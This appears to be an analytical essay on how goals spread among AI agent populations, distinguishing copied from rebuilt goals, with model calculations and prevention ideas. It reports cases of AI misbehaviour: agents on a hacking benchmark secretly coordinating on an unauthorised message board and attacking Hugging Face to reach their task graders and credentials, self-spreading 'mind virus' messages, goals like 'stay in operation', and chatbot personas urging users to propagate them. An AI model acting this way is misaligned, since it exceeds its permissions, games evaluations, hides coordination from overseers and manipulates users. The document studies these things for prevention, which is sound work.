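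*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included both attraction and selection. Each population had 20 agents that ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A separate call to Claude created the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions that let it add, remove or reframe almost anything.

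One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another had no fines for mistakes but charged for every token, the small chunks of text that a model produces. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and chose the new agents' parents at random. Rewriting continued, but no prompt had an advantage, so any steady trend would come from the rewriting itself. (*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses the same principle to study how language models change computer programs.) Pilgrim and colleagues repeated each condition ten times.

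| Condition | Accuracy in the first round | Accuracy in the last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. If the rise is real, rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, which helps with arithmetic. In that case, looking only at the market with fines would overstate the effect of selection. The neutral condition's rise of 29 percentage points is about half of the 57-point rise in that market. But this bias in rewriting probably accounts for less than half of the market's rise, because the neutral condition replaced agents more than two and a half times as often, so its prompts were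 rewritten more.

The market that charged for tokens gives clearer evidence about selection. It replaced agents about as often as the neutral condition did, and any bias in rewriting seems to have favoured longer and more accurate answers. Yet the agents' answers became short and usually wrong. Prompts from late in the runs described the agent as a silent calculator or told it not to show any reasoning. In eight of the ten runs, the final population all descended from one founding agent, which never happened in the neutral runs. Selection therefore outweighed any bias from rewriting, even though a language model rewrote every new prompt under loose instructions.

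This selection was strong, since about a tenth of the population went bankrupt in each round and only the five most profitable agents could supply new prompts. Weaker selection might not have overcome the same bias. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded each agent's parent, so one could calculate both terms of the Price equation from their data, but they do not report that calculation. Subtracting the neutral result gives only a rough estimate of the two terms, because selection also changes which prompts Claude rewrites.

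Accuracy had no price in the second market, but it fell because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Soubki and colleagues found the same kind of hitchhiking in training. None of the agents knew the payment rule or got any feedback, so they couldn't have worked out that short answers paid. A goal could also spread among agents by hitchhiking, if prompts that mention it happened to produce cheaper work. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their cheap, useless agents to the selfish ones that Hendrycks predicted.

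The neutral condition also addresses a weakness in an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. Their agents played a game in which they could donate to one another, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the more successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that these changes could have come from a bias in how each model writes new strategies rather than from selection among the old ones.

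When Hintze's tiny self-replicating models made random errors in copying an inherited program, the parts of the program under selection adapted and the rest drifted. In Perez and colleagues' chains, however, even properties that nobody selected moved towards particular values. This is probably because a large language model has learned from so much text that the changes it makes are rarely neutral. Hintze's models were trained only to repeat a single program, so their training did not bias their errors towards any particular content.

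Outside the laboratory, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied about 179,000 agents over 100 days on Moltbook, a discussion site built for AI agents. In this paper, "attraction" means that agents join communities that already suit them. Posts within many specialised communities became more alike, and the vocabularies of different communities grew further apart. Agents that stayed a long time did not change their language much, but newcomers already wrote somewhat like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

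Differences in how long agents stay active resemble selection more than reconstruction, although the agents didn't reproduce. When agents move between communities, a goal can become common in one community without becoming more common overall. This sorting is neither selection nor reconstruction, but someone who sampled only one community could mistake it for either. Li and colleagues describe the agents as working mainly from fixed system prompts, apparently without long-term memory, so the agents had little opportunity to change. The result might be quite different for agents that edit their own instructions.

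In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, selection acted on accuracy and token use, and no experiment seems to have made the same comparison for goals. *MicroVerse* (2026) has some of what such an experiment would need. Each of its simulated agents has a written profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it can revise when it reflects on important memories. The simulation records each profile at fixed intervals, and again when the run ends or the agent dies. Researchers could use such records to study how agents rewrite their goals and whether agents with certain goals live longer. To measure selection fully, they would also need a record of how many successors each agent leaves.

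## How could copied goals be told apart from rebuilt ones, and why does it matter?

If 80% of the goal files in a population contain "stay in operation", the files alone don't show whether agents copied the line or kept rebuilding it. The difference matters when somebody tries to remove the goal.

### Removing the carriers

Suppose 800 of 1,000 agents have the goal, and operators delete 792 of those 800, or 99%. Eight of the 208 remaining agents have it, so its share has fallen from 80% to 3.8%. The table shows what happens next in two versions of the two-type model. In the rewriting population, the rates of gain (20%) and loss (5%) are the same as before, and all agents leave the same number of successors. In the copying population, agents copy files exactly, and those with the goal leave 10% more successors than those without it.

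| Generations after the removal | Frequent rewriting, no selection | Exact copying, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 6% |
| 10 | 76% | 9% |
| 49 | 80% | 81% |

Deleting the last eight carriers as well would barely change the first column, because the other agents would bring the goal back to 61% in five generations and 75% in ten. In the copying population, the goal would never return unless someone reintroduced it. But if even one in 1,000 successors gained the line by accident and carriers kept their 10% advantage, the goal would return to 80% of a large population after about 63 generations.

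Strong selection can also make a goal recover quickly, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that agents are rebuilding it. If agents with the goal left twice as many successors as other agents, exact copying would take the goal from 3.8% to 56% of the population in five generations. Removing every agent with the goal is a better test, because selection can't spread a goal that no agent has. Researchers would also have to remove the goal from backups, memories and messages, since agents might otherwise copy it from there.

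### What each account predicts

Few operators would delete most of a working population to find out, but other evidence can help. The table shows what to expect if goals are purely copied or purely rebuilt.

| Question | Copying, with selection | Rebuilding, with shared biases |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the successors of an unusual parent resemble? | Their parent | Often the population's common form |
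| Does odd wording survive? | Yes, along with the goal | Rarely, even if the goal does |
| Do isolated lineages reach the same goal? | Only if they started with it | Yes, from different starting points |
| Does a different model change the outcome? | Not if it copies the same files and carriers keep the same advantage | Yes, if its biases differ |
| Do carriers leave more successors? | Yes | They don't need to |

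Once a goal is common, most agents resemble their parents whether they copied the goal or rebuilt it, so the successors of agents without the goal are more informative. Suppose 80% of agents have the goal. Among the successors of the other 20%, none would have it under exact copying, and 20% of these successors would have it under frequent rewriting. In the earlier example where agents guessed their predecessor's goal from one weak clue, 71% would have it. However, successors could also adopt the goal by following the majority. To distinguish conformity from a shared bias, one could place agents in a group where the goal is rare. Conformists would drop it, while agents with a shared bias would keep adding it.

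In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) worked out further predictions for human culture. In their simulations, each cultural item is a point in a square, and its two coordinates could stand for features such as the size and width of an arrowhead. New items replace all the old ones at every step. Under selection, the program picks two old items at random and copies the one closer to the centre, with a random error. Under what they call convergent transformation, it picks one old item at random and produces a new one that tends to be nearer the centre.

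Selection and convergent change both keep the population near the centre. Copying without either doesn't, because even tiny errors add up and the average drifts. Biologists reason similarly when they treat an unusually stable molecular sequence as a sign of selection. That inference would be unsafe for goal files, because convergent changes can produce the same stability.

Acerbi and colleagues looked for differences between the processes by starting populations in one corner of the square. Under selection, new items resembled their sources equally well throughout, and the population moved to the centre in small steps. Under convergence, new items resembled their sources poorly at first, but the resemblance improved quickly as the population jumped towards the centre. Larger populations settled faster under selection, while population size made no difference under convergence.

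The rewriting population shows the same change in resemblance. Just after the removal, 81% of successors match their parents on whether they have the goal. This rises to 92% once the goal is back at 80%, although agents rewrite files exactly as before. An observer who measured only the later figure would make the same mistake as the visitor to Morin's photocopier. The jump is a less reliable sign because, as Acerbi and colleagues note, gentler convergence can look like gradual climbing. The pull in the 50-step chains of rewritten text may have been this gentle.

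### Odd wording and changes of model

Suppose one goal file says "stay in operation, like a heron". Many agents with a job might think of staying in operation, but few would think of herons. If hundreds of later files mention herons, agents have probably been copying the line. If the goal spreads but the mention of herons disappears, they have probably been rebuilding it. Similarly, when Hawaiian speakers borrow English words, *t*, *d*, *s*, *z* and *g* all become *k*, so the word survives but loses much of its original sound. Finding herons in later files would only establish that agents copied the line. It could have become common by chance, or because it was in the file of an agent that had many successors for other reasons.

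Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested something close to this. They designed messages to persuade an AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on, then followed the messages through chains of up to ten encounters. After its encounter, each agent kept its files but lost the conversation. When agents used their own words, the ideas tended to drift towards versions they found more acceptable. One message began as a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology, and was later reduced to a claim that they depended on the type of computer they ran on. Another began as a call for AI rights and became a practice of treating the next mind as real.

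Messages kept spreading at about the same rate even as their content changed. The instruction to pass something on could therefore survive when the original idea did not, and counting only "infected" agents would not have revealed that loss. Some of the more stable messages told agents to reproduce parts of the text word for word, so agents copied those parts instead of rebuilding them.

Themes such as consciousness, persistence and "resonance" also kept appearing in messages about quite different ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models associate these themes with spreading an ideology. This looks like attraction, but a language model wrote the variations and the researchers selected the ones that spread best, so some of the similarity may come from that one model's habits.

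In teams of six coding agents, a message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This difference is ambiguous evidence about rebuilding, because a model can affect whether a message spreads by refusing it as well as by altering it. A better comparison would also examine what the agents that accepted the message wrote next.

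*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) uses a design that could help tell copied goals from rebuilt ones. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Twelve models wrote a total of 4,536 fables with no system prompt, with Sydney's original prompt, or with a prompt that relied on what they had learned about Sydney in training. If the wording of the original prompt has the most influence, the models should resemble one another more when they have it than when they have to rebuild Sydney from memory.

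Isolated populations can still reach the same goal because selection favours it in each of them. It is therefore better to follow single lineages in which every agent has one successor, as in the experiment where models rewrote their own system prompts. Even then, agreement between agents with similar training isn't independent evidence, because they may all have read the same text.

Counting successors is the most direct check on selection, if there is also a neutral comparison like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. If the goal spreads only because another trait in its carriers' files gives them an advantage, removing that advantage would mean changing the other trait.

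### What to do about an unwanted goal

Limiting reproduction works well against copied goals. If operators turned the carriers' 10% advantage into a 10% disadvantage, the goal would fall from 80% to below 1% in 57 generations under exact copying. In the rewriting population, the same disadvantage would leave it at 74%.

To make a rebuilt goal less common, operators would instead need to change the training or circumstances that produce it, which takes time. If retraining cut the rate at which agents gain the goal from 20% to 2%, the share of agents with it would eventually settle at 29%, but would still be 53% after ten generations. It would be faster to retrain the model first and then delete 99% of carriers. Ten generations later, 17% of agents would have the goal, compared with 76% if operators deleted carriers without retraining. Retraining alone would do little about files that a script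 copies exactly, unless the new model read them differently.

Warning agents might be easier than either. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. The warning presumably works by making agents more suspicious of what others send them, so there is less reason to expect it to stop an agent from coming up with the same goal by itself.

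Blocking particular wording could cause different problems depending on whether agents copy a goal or rebuild it. If copied goals spread by selection, any variant that gets past the filter can multiply, so variants that evade it may become more common. If agents rebuild the goal, the blocked wording should keep reappearing in the output of agents that have never seen it. Some paraphrases would get through in either case, so the repeated return of the blocked wording is a more useful sign of whether agents are copying or rebuilding.

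### The agents' message board

The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened, based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

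A removal test had happened by accident a few days earlier. Agents were already using a message board in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. New runs began the next day. By 8 July, agents had started another board, and about five hours later an agent that didn't know about the new board started the one that became the main board. The practice of leaving messages for other agents came back after its written record was gone, much as a rebuilt goal would.

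The test can't show why the habit came back. The agents worked in similar surroundings, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so asking for help was an obvious idea. They could also have learned the habit during training. OpenAI reported that agents had used unauthorised boards in training since May, but METR's investigation did not cover training. If training had rewarded the habit, selection at that stage would have produced the bias that later agents shared.

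The sequence is clearer for personal mailboxes. One agent created a folder labelled as its "mailbox" on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own and called it an "inbox". METR thinks this was a separate invention, and the different name fits that. The following day, a third agent explicitly copied the naming pattern from an inbox it had just inspected. So agents invented the practice at least twice before there is clear evidence of copying, and the arbitrary choice of name helps to distinguish invention from copying.

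Participation in the attack spread much faster. On 11 July, it rose from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that the attack could work. METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

- 97 wanted access to the program that scored their tasks, or information about it
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
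- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work
- 21 wanted to help other agents

These numbers suggest that the agents did more than imitate one another. Most already wanted to pass an impossible task, and news from the board gave them the same reason to adopt a new instrumental goal. However, the plan came from the board, and few of them would have found it alone. The classifications are only rough support for this interpretation, because the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail and an agent's stated reasons may be incomplete.

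The adoption curve can't show whether agents joined because others had joined or because they all saw the same news. To tell these explanations apart, we would need agents that had read the news without seeing how many others were acting on it. The transcripts also came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they can't show how the rest of the tens of thousands of agents would have responded. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran one internal model, so there is little basis for comparing models.

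There was almost no opportunity for selection based on how many successors an agent left, because OpenAI decided which agents to launch. Some agents could still become much more influential than others by recruiting. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator, though most of its assignments were for other projects. Whether this was selection depends on whether one counts plans or agents, as with drafts.

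A second accidental removal is even harder to interpret. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so it is impossible to know whether they would have revived the attack.

The wipe on 6 July is the more useful of the two for prevention. Erasing the messages stopped agents from copying them but didn't stop agents from starting another board. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Removing those tasks would have taken away a reason to cheat that hundreds of agents shared. Better isolation would also have helped, whatever the agents' motives, by keeping one agent's discovery from reaching the others.

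### Chatbot personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a case in which people carried the messages. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot. These personas often talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and encouraged users to help create more of them. Lopez found almost no sign of the pattern before January 2025, but it became much more common in April.

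Users spread the personas in two ways. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona, while "spores" contain enough information to restore a particular one. A spore therefore depends more on copying, while a seed may leave most of the content to the model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half the attempts produced a similar persona. A commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion conveys little information because the other proteins could already take that shape.

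GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases, although other models could keep a persona going. The phenomenon became less common in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. A shared bias in GPT-4o would explain the decline, but so would a loss of carriers, since the withdrawal removed both the bias and the running personas.

Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and bases this partly on the fact that users were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere and thought someone had stolen them. This suggests that the users hadn't knowingly copied one another. It is weaker evidence that the models produced the themes independently, because they share much of their training text. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) also points out that later models may have been trained on the personas' own posts.

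Many personas used the word "ache" for their lack of continuity between conversations. Lopez leaves open whether they arrived at it separately or copied it. A commenter who had collected similar writing from earlier models recognised the broader themes but had never seen "the ache". The themes could therefore be an old tendency of language models, while the word is either a newer habit of GPT-4o or something that spread through posts and prompts.

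*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the underlying idea reproduces, rather than the persona. It predicts that selection will produce different strains for different routes of transmission. An idea that spreads through a long private relationship has to keep its user functioning, whereas one that spreads through public posts can do more harm. Useful behaviour such as seed-spreading should also last longer than arbitrary decoration such as spirals. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, though with few users there may not have been enough generations for strains to separate. If the spirals are rebuilt rather than copied, they should last as long as people use models that tend to produce them. A new survey could now compare the two predictions.

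Lopez's records can't show whether the personas that spread were better at spreading than the ones that didn't. The search covered public posts, so it would have missed any persona that never led its user to post. Another commenter suggested that many users thought they were helping a sentient being. If so, their beliefs also help explain why some prompts spread and others didn't.

Lopez recommends leaving texts about spirals out of future training data. This would help if models learned the persona from those texts, but less if the tendency predates them or if users keep pasting in seeds and spores. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* proposes testing this by asking models from before 2025 neutral questions about the gap between conversations, or by training two otherwise identical models, one with the texts and one without. If the model trained without them still talked about an "ache",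 filtering the training data would not be enough.
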